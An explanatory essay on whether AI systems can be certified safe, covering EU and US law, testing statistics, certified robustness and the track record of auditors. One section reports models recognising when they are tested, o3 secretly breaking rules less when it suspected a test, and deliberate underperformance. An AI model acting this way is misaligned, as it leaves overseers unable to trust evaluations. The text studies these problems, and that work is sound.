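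## Can anyone certify that an advanced AI model is safe?

The tumour software and the hiring tool each have one job, so an assessor can at least say what they are supposed to do. The same general-purpose AI model, by contrast, may answer customers' questions, write code and, inside another company's product, shortlist job applicants. Neither EU law nor the American state laws on the most advanced models provide a certificate that such a model is safe. Instead, authorities supervise the developers, developers publish reports about themselves, and from 2028 Illinois will require outside audits.

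### What the AI Office does

Article 43 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, not models. One of the scope codes for notified bodies covers generative AI, but the European Union designed it to be used with a code for a regulated product or a biometric system. A notified body can therefore assess a talking toy that contains a language model, but not the model on its own.

The AI Office supervises the models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whose failures could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. Their providers must notify the Commission and then assess and reduce the risks. The Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. It prefers to start by talking to the provider, but it can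 demand information or access to a model, require safety measures, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's source code, its weights (parameters) and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, so the provider cannot see which tests the evaluators run. Notified bodies get much less access, since they may examine a face-identification model's parameters only as a last resort.

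These evaluations are for enforcement, so a model that passes one does not receive a certificate. A decision to close formal proceedings is not an approval either, and the Commission can reopen them if the provider's information was wrong or the risks change significantly.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It can choose them through a public call or a tender, or directly from the Act's scientific panel, which has 60 members according to GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act*. To judge their independence, it considers any owners, managers, staff or resources they share with a provider. It also considers their earlier appointments and their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

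### When the code of practice calls for outside evaluators

Most providers of the most advanced models have signed a code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among them, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Following the code helps a provider show that it complies, but creates no presumption of conformity. Under its safety chapter, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate a model in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

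- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The signatory must foresee no materially different risks, the model may not score higher on relevant benchmarks, and there must be no known difference that would materially increase the risk.
- The signatory searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

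The first exception is sensible for minor updates. But a model that was on the market before the code came out can serve as the reference if the signatory knows enough about it and has no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. A new model may therefore go without outside evaluation because it is similar to an older model that no outsider evaluated.

The second exception matters more because evaluators are scarce. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of this kind.

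An evaluator counts as independent if it has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory or its subsidiaries and associates, and reaches its conclusions free from the signatory's control. A fee for one evaluation presumably does not make an evaluator dependent, since otherwise hardly anyone would do the work, but an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer should not count as independent. Evaluators also need expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models, and good information security. They do not need accreditation, so a university laboratory could qualify if the developer does not fund it.

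An evaluator that passes this test may have trouble passing the Commission's, because its work for signatories creates the contracts that the Commission considers when it judges independence. The most experienced evaluators may all have recently worked for the companies the Commission wants to examine.

The code gives evaluators decent working conditions. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and it provides for access to a version of the model with few safeguards where appropriate. The signatory may not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without the evaluators' permission. But the signatory still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote.

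### Three American states, one audit

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate large developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. All three cover companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The laws concern catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

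California and New York rely on developers to assess themselves and publish the results (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). Only Illinois requires an independent audit. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire a third party to audit them every year from 2028. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and show competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The law doesn't require auditors to be licensed or accredited, and developers choose their own.

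An accounting firm or a university could therefore qualify by hiring a few specialists. But a university whose endowment holds shares in the developer probably could not. It is less clear whether a research grant from the developer would count as a financial interest, because the law does not define the term.

The audit covers the section of the law that requires the developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so it mainly checks whether the developer follows its own framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets danger thresholds and reduces risks, but the law does not set the thresholds.

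Suppose a developer commits in its framework not to release a model that scores above 80 on a 100-question test of knowledge useful for biological weapons. If the auditor finds that the developer ran the test before release, that the model scored 74 and that the right managers approved the release, the developer has complied on this point. The law does not require the auditor to decide whether the questions were good or whether 80 was too high a limit.

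An auditor could still go further, because the same section prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer knew its test was worthless and still used it to call the model low-risk, the auditor could report that. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

The lead auditor signs the report to certify "the results of the audit". A developer could truthfully advertise that an independent auditor had examined it under Illinois law, but not that anyone had certified its model as safe. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, so customers can see any criticisms that aren't redacted.

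A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For any company the audit rule covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity will probably be the stronger incentive to comply.

### State-designated certifiers

Another California bill, SB 813, introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have given private certificates a legal effect. Under the original version, the state's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. A certificate would have helped a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injury or property damage.

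The proposal had an advantage over the later Illinois law, because a public official would have vetted the certifiers and could have removed bad ones. But its legal protection would have given developers good reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and an injured person would have had to argue against that certifier's finding in court. The proposal relied heavily on private judgement, even though no one can prove much about these models. The bill stalled in the California Senate in 2025. The Illinois law has neither state-designated auditors nor this kind of legal protection.

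### What testing can show

The statistics behind TÜV AUSTRIA's tests also apply to general-purpose models. If a model handles 3,000 requests without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. For any run without failures, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of requests.

Even a failure rate that low can produce many failures in a widely used model. At a million requests a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the testers would need about three million trials without a failure. The tolerable number depends on the kind of failure, because people might accept a thousand wrong dates a day but not a single set of usable instructions for a nerve agent.

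The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the testers made their 3,000 requests by rewording 30 questions, they may have learned little more than they would have from 30 trials, which would put the limit near 10%.

Attackers are a bigger problem, because they do not choose requests at random. Even if each attempt had only a 0.1% chance of success, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from each failure and share what works. Once someone posts a working prompt on a public forum, the average failure rate from the test is a very poor measure of the danger.

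Tests are much better at finding danger than at ruling it out. One successful attack proves that the model can fail in that way.

### What a mathematical certificate proves

Computer scientists also use "certified" for properties they can prove. The best-known example is randomised smoothing, a way to make image classifiers harder to fool. The method runs the classifier on many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide margin, a small enough change to the picture cannot overturn it.

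Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 how large the change can be:

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the radius within which the answer cannot change, and σ is the strength of the noise. The most common answer has a probability of at least p_A, and every other answer has a probability of at most p_B. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is about −2.33, so R is roughly 0.25 × 4.65, or 1.16. The size of a change to the picture is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in colour values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. Any change smaller than 1.16 does not alter the answer.

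This guarantee holds however clever the attacker is, but it is very narrow. Turning one black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, which gives a size of √3, or about 1.73, and that is already too large for the certificate to cover. The certificate also shows only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. And because the method estimates the probabilities from samples, the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

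Later researchers extended the method to larger models. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and his colleagues guaranteed correct answers for 49% of test pictures against changes of up to 0.5. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by placing a ready-made noise-removing model in front of a large classifier.

Text is harder, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, a defense against attacks that disguise a harmful request by adding gibberish to the end. A safety filter reads the whole prompt, then reads it again without the last token (a word or part of a word), then without the last two, up to a set limit. If the filter catches the original request on its own, it will also catch the request with gibberish added, up to that limit.

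An attacker can still reword the request or spread it over several conversations, and the guarantee offers no protection against requests the filter doesn't recognise. The method also does not prove that a chatbot will never help anyone build a weapon, because that would first require a mathematical definition of "help".

### Why careful evaluations can still mislead

Outside evaluators often see only what the developer chooses to show them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant deeper access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can also influence when an evaluation happens, what it covers and whether the results are published. An evaluator with only a customer's access may be unable to tell whether the model itself refuses dangerous requests or a separate filter blocks them. If a filter blocks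 them, someone who steals the model could run it without that protection.

The results also go out of date quickly because developers adjust the model, its instructions and the surrounding software. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks. By comparison, a notified body's certificate for face-identification software can last four years. A certificate for a frontier model would need to name the exact version and end automatically when something important changes.

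The most awkward problem is that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked several models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into those from tests and those from real use. The best performer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. People scored 0.92, but stronger models have come out since.

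This matters because models may behave differently when they think they are being tested. Also in 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules secretly. In their tests, the rate of secret rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often reasoned that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced the rule-breaking. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model thinks nobody is checking.

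Three thousand successful trials are also weak evidence of how a model will behave in real use if it recognised all of them as tests. The EU's code of practice rightly tells signatories to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by deliberately underperforming, but none of them can be sure of having done so.

### Test before sale, grade the audits, or wait

Germany's testing companies want compulsory tests before the most powerful models go on sale. In September 2026 TÜV-Verband proposed that authorities or independent testing organisations with a public mandate carry out these tests. Its president, Dirk Stenkamp, pointed to recent safety incidents. TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten* presents a joint white paper with TÜV AI.Lab that also calls for a binding international framework.

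The proposal would stop developers from deciding alone when a model is ready, and it would also create work for the association's members. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, lists clear rules on testing general-purpose models among the association's aims in a German lobbying register (TÜV Rheinland's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026)). But a test that decides whether a product may be sold needs a pass mark, and nobody has agreed on one.

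Brundage and colleagues avoid a single pass mark. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What an auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
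| 2 | The company's own test results can be reproduced, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3 | The company carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Records from the hardware confirm compliance, even if the company tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

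They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced companies. Levels 3 and 4 were not feasible when they wrote in January 2026, and the cost figures are very uncertain. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can do damage inside it before being released. An accreditation programme and a body to supervise auditors would fill the gap that Illinois left.

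The scheme's main strength is that its conclusions are modest enough to be true, but buyers may not read them. "Audited at AI Assurance Level 1" sounds impressive, although at that level the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. Some contributors work for AIUC and UL Solutions, which sell AI certificates, though being listed as a contributor does not mean that they or their employers endorse every claim.

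A third group thinks the science is not ready for certificates. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued in *We Need a Science of Evals* (2024) that the field was too young to support strong claims about safety. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies that would face the tests, likewise says that the lack of technical standards can lead assessors to design their studies inconsistently. If two competent assessors can reach different verdicts on the same model, a certificate may reflect only the developer's choice of assessor.

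The sceptics are right about certificates that call a model safe, but their objection is a poor argument against compulsory testing. Medicines regulators cannot prove that a new drug is harmless either, but they require trials, weigh the results, and monitor the drug after it goes on sale. A government could treat frontier models the same way and require an audit at level 1 or 2 before release. The auditor would report what it had tested and what it might have missed. A public authority would then decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable and be accountable for the decision.

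## How reliable are certifiers, and who pays when they are wrong?

Auditors of AI systems often have a reason to leave out bad news, because the company they assess chose them, pays them and can hire someone else next time. Illinois allows this arrangement for its audits of AI developers, and notified bodies mostly work under it too, despite their strict independence rules.

Suppose a certifier makes a profit of €20,000 a year from the company behind the hiring tool and expects to keep that customer for five years. Refusing a certificate could then cost the certifier €100,000. If it issues an undeserved certificate, there may be a 2% chance that anyone finds out, and the scandal might cost it €1 million. The expected loss is only €20,000, so the certifier is better off financially if it is lenient. It may only have to accept a small sample or interpret an unclear result in the company's favour,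 without taking a bribe.

Certifiers argue that they have reason to be strict because their business depends on their reputation. If leniency carries a 2% chance of a scandal that would cost a certifier €10 million, the expected loss is €200,000, and strictness is more profitable. The argument works for a certifier with a lot to lose, but only if people can discover that its certificates are wrong. With hiring software they often can't, because rejected applicants rarely learn how the software treated them.

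Adverse selection can also make a seal unreliable, even if the certifier is honest. Dubious companies gain more from a seal than well-known companies with good records, which customers already trust. If the seal is cheap and the checks are light, dubious companies will apply in greater numbers, and companies with the seal may end up being less trustworthy than those without it.

### Websites with a privacy seal were worse

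This seems to have happened to TRUSTe, a seller of privacy seals that the FTC later pursued for skipping its annual checks. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's member list with SiteAdvisor's ratings across about half a million popular websites. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Visitors could not easily see these problems themselves.

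| Websites | Number rated | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal is good news only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

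BBBOnLine, a rival seal provider, checked applicants more thoroughly and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members did better than average, although three bad sites are too few to prove much. But its checks were slow and few sites joined, apparently deterred by the strictness, and it eventually closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change something first. It could also fairly have objected that its rules were about privacy, while SiteAdvisor mostly measured spam and unwanted software. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal under TRUSTe's rules, though most visitors probably didn't know that. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which is a reason for some caution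 about the ratings but hardly explains why sites with the seal did worse than sites without it.

None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. This trend is only approximate, because he judged past members by their behaviour at the time of his study. He attributes the increase to users learning slowly, which lets worse companies profit for years from the good name that respectable early members give a seal.

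AI seals may well follow the same pattern, since their first holders also tend to be established companies. The danger is greatest for seals that rely on a questionnaire and a fee. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate takes months of work and two visits from auditors, which should put off the worst applicants. No comparable study of AI certificates seems to exist, but one would be fairly easy to do for hiring tools. Researchers could run the same test CVs through certified and uncertified products and see which products did better.

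### Polluters who could not choose their auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy for the conflict of interest. Industrial plants with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. For two years, the researchers and the state regulator left 240 plants under the usual system and changed four things for another 233, which they had picked at random:

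- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the usual system, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because much lower ones would have attracted attention. With the changes, false passes became 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked for both groups of plants at the same time reported more honestly on the plants that could not choose them, so the problem was not just a few dishonest firms.

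The plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

Even before the experiment, low prices were a sign that some auditors had probably never taken the samples. Plants under the usual system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was less than Duflo and colleagues thought a proper one cost at most of the plants. The new fee in the experiment was 45,000 rupees. Someone buying an AI audit can likewise compare the price with what the promised tests would cost to run.

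The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most, though they found some evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect of its own. Two years is also a short time for auditors and engineers to find ways of colluding. About 30% of the plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year, and the reform did not noticeably change this.

Repeat measurements look especially promising for AI because a laboratory can test exactly the same version of a hiring tool twice, whereas emissions vary from day to day, so two honest readings can differ. A second team could draw new CVs from the same source and compare its results with the first team's. This would work much less well for a judgement such as whether human oversight is adequate, because two honest assessors might disagree. Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. If only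 three firms can evaluate an advanced model and all three want the developer's other business, choosing one at random achieves little.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City requires an outside check that the EU does not. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

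The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 215 of 412 white men (52.2%) and 95 of 226 Black men (42.0%), so the ratio for Black men is about 0.81. In American discrimination practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look more closely, but the New York law sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

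Native American women are the only group in the example with a ratio below 0.8. The tool selects 7 of 17 of them, for a ratio of 0.79. The rules let auditors exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, including this one. The exclusion has a statistical reason, since one more successful applicant would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But it also means that the smallest groups can be left out of the audits year after year.

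An independent auditor must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment". Three things disqualify an auditor:

- having helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, even in the past
- working for the vendor or the employer during the audit
- having a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either of them during the audit

The audit fee evidently does not count as a financial interest, because otherwise no paid auditor would qualify. The definition also contains no test of competence. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city does not approve auditors, and a vendor may hire one to examine its own tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also largely let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret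 it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would, and found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The rest did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily enough, for example by giving its score more weight than any other criterion. Two companies can therefore use the same software, and only one of them may need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or is hiding a bad result. The paper calls this situation "null compliance".

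Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8. This may mean the tools are fair, but the researchers suspected that employers publish good results and withhold bad ones, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains. A bad audit could help a rejected applicant sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the fine for not publishing the audit, which is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Later researchers found more audits but not many more employers. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, and found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

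The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025 and found its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. Some of these concerned the auditors' independence, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

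The city had relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff called its hotline to test it, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look into why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

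That may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement in general from the department, which has a new commissioner from the FTC and more money and staff. Still, the law's first years mostly showed that requiring an independent audit achieves little if employers decide whether they need one and hardly anyone reads the result.

### How industrial silicone got past TÜV Rheinland

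The best-known failure of a European notified body involved breast implants. In 1997 the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, to do the assessment that EU medical device law required. TÜV Rheinland had to examine PIP's quality system, check the implants' design documents and make regular inspections. Its job did not include testing every batch.

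The documents described an approved medical silicone, but PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. Its staff could hide the evidence before inspections because TÜV Rheinland announced its visits. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between November 1998 and November 2008, and in that time it never looked at PIP's business records or had the implants examined. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that unusually many implants were rupturing. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

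A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison. But PIP had collapsed, so many of the women tried to get compensation from TÜV Rheinland, which said that PIP had deceived it too.

One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012 and claimed €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body had to do. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15), decided on 16 February 2017, the EU court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but that they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations if they had evidence that a device might not comply.

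The EU court also held that the role of notified bodies is to protect patients as well as to serve the manufacturer. Whether a patient can claim damages from a careless notified body depends on national law, but that law must not make such claims practically impossible or treat them worse than similar domestic claims.

Schmitt lost in June 2017, when the German court decided that TÜV Rheinland had had no evidence that called for more than the normal checks. But in another PIP case in February 2020 (VII ZR 151/18), the same court ruled that the legal duties of notified bodies protect patients, so a patient can claim damages if a notified body culpably breaches them. It sent the case back to a lower court to examine the facts.

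French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the appeal court's ruling in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The dispute was partly about whether careful auditors would have noticed that PIP was buying too little approved silicone for the number of implants it made. So more than ten years after the fraud was discovered, women with the same implants, certified by the same company, could win in one country and lose in another.

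A dishonest AI provider could similarly give the assessor one version of its software and sell another. This is at least easy to check. The assessor can record a cryptographic hash of the tested version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and later compare it with the hash of the version on sale. If the software runs only on the provider's servers, the assessor can send it test cases from an ordinary customer account.

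Whether audits are announced also matters. EU device law now requires notified bodies to carry out an unannounced audit at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but does not expressly require any of them to be unannounced. A notified body that audited providers of face-identification software only by appointment would repeat the arrangement that PIP exploited.

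### What a certificate is worth in a product liability case

The provider of an AI system remains responsible for it after certification, and authorities can act against a system that presents a risk even if it complies with the AI Act. Other laws govern compensation. The most important for physical injuries is the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It expressly covers software, including AI, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

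Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products placed on the market after that date. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the new directive against a private company. The courts would apply the existing national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as possible.

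Normally the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. But a court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered. Suppose the AI in a toy robot fails to stop its arm and breaks a child's finger. If the family can show that the system was less robust than the AI Act requires, they do not have to find the fault in the code. The manufacturer can still try to rebut the presumption. The family can rely on the Act's requirements only once they apply to the toy, which for Annex I products will be in August 2028.

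Breaking a rule about paperwork would let a court presume a defect only if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. Courts can also presume a defect in other cases, such as when the manufacturer refuses to disclose court-ordered evidence or when an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

The directive has no matching rule in the manufacturer's favour. A certificate is evidence that somebody examined the product and was satisfied, and a court can weigh it according to how good the examination was. A notified body's certificate for the robot would help to show that it met the requirements when the assessors saw it, but would not prove that it was safe on the day of the accident. The manufacturer has a defence if complying with mandatory legal requirements caused the defect, but not if it followed a voluntary standard and passed an audit.

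A certificate can even hurt the company that paid for it. If the assessor warned in the report that the robot sometimes failed to recognise small hands, the family will want to show the court that warning. A company should therefore commission a serious audit only if it intends to fix what the auditors find.

The rejected job applicant could not claim under this directive, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. Discrimination or lost income is not enough by itself. The applicant would have to use discrimination law, usually against the employer, and the employer would have to check whether its contract allows it to recover its losses from the vendor. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

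### Can people who relied on a certificate sue the certifier?

The Product Liability Directive's list of who can be liable includes manufacturers, importers and in some cases online platforms, but not certifiers. A company that paid for a careless assessment can sue the certifier for breach of contract, but an employer or a patient who relied on the certificate usually has no contract with the certifier and needs another legal basis to sue.

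Courts have been most willing to find that a certifier owed a duty of care when someone was physically hurt. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a Californian woman slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal. The appeal court allowed her to sue the publisher for negligent misrepresentation because it had lent its name to the shoes for profit and encouraged readers to trust the seal. In the English case *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger injured in it.

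Financial and property losses are harder to recover. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor from a classification society, which certifies ships, let a damaged vessel sail after temporary repairs. It sank with its cargo. The House of Lords decided that the society owed the cargo's owners no duty of care. One reason was that the owners and the shipping company already had a system for dividing and insuring such losses, and another layer of liability would have made shipping more expensive.

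On this reasoning, a laboratory that carelessly certified a robot as safe around children would be in a weak position if a child got hurt. An employer who lost money on a bad hiring tool would find it harder to win, but would have a better chance if the certifier had addressed its report to that employer and known how the employer would use it. The rejected applicant never saw the certificate, so she did not rely on it. The German ruling of 2020 would probably not help her either, because it rests on the statutory duties of notified bodies, and a private certifier of hiring tools has no such duties.

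Certifiers also try to disclaim liability. Edelman noted that TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications. A disclaimer may work against a business that agreed to it but is much less likely to work against an injured child, and many legal systems restrict attempts to exclude liability for injuries.

Edelman wanted trust certifiers to be liable for their worst mistakes if they had failed to take reasonable care. This seems right for AI as well, because a certifier now earns a fee for approving a product and often loses little if the approval was a mistake. Liability would make certificates more expensive, and cautious certifiers might refuse unusual products or add so many qualifications that the certificate is useless. A negligence rule reduces these risks because it does not require certifiers to guarantee the product. TÜV Rheinland's defence, that a determined fraudster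 can fool a careful auditor, would still succeed if the auditor had been careful.

### What would make certifiers more reliable

Random assignment of auditors and pooled fees have the best evidence behind them. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the Gujarat reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, though they call the figures tentative. A private scheme could do the same without a law if its owner collected the fees and assigned each vendor an accredited auditor at random. Vendors might then prefer an easier scheme, so this would work better if large buyers or regulators required it.

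Certifiers can object that customers should be free to reward good work, and that an auditor drawn at random may know little about the product. The second objection is serious for complicated AI systems, which an auditor may need weeks to understand. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. For example, a vendor might keep its assigned auditor for three years, as long as it could not dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome report.

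Gujarat already had compulsory rotation before the experiment. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for filing false reports. Firms still produced false passes on a large scale, because a new auditor also wants to be known as easy to work with. Rotation is hard to recommend on its own, since it did not prevent this and it makes every new firm learn the system from scratch.

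Publishing audit reports lets buyers, journalists and rival auditors check the work. Companies worry that publication would reveal trade secrets, show attackers where a system is weak, and invite lawsuits. The first two worries justify redacting some details. The third is harder to deal with, because it gives companies a reason to withhold bad audits, as seems to have happened in New York. A rule could require companies to register each audit before it starts, as researchers do with clinical trials, so that everyone could see which results were never published.

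Insurance mainly settles who pays when a certifier is wrong. The AI Act requires notified bodies to have it, and private certifiers should have it too, because a small firm could not compensate hundreds of injured people by itself. It does little to keep certifiers honest if the insurer charges careful and careless ones the same premium.

All of this needs someone to supervise the assessors. In 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, the United States created a body to oversee the auditors of listed companies. It can decide who may do the audits, investigate auditors and impose fines. Supervision takes money and expertise, and the supervisor can be as careless as the people it supervises. New York City's department missed at least 16 of the potential problems that the Comptroller's staff found in the same companies' audits. The city could start by keeping a public register of every bias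 audit and repeating the tests in one audit in five, the rate used in Gujarat.
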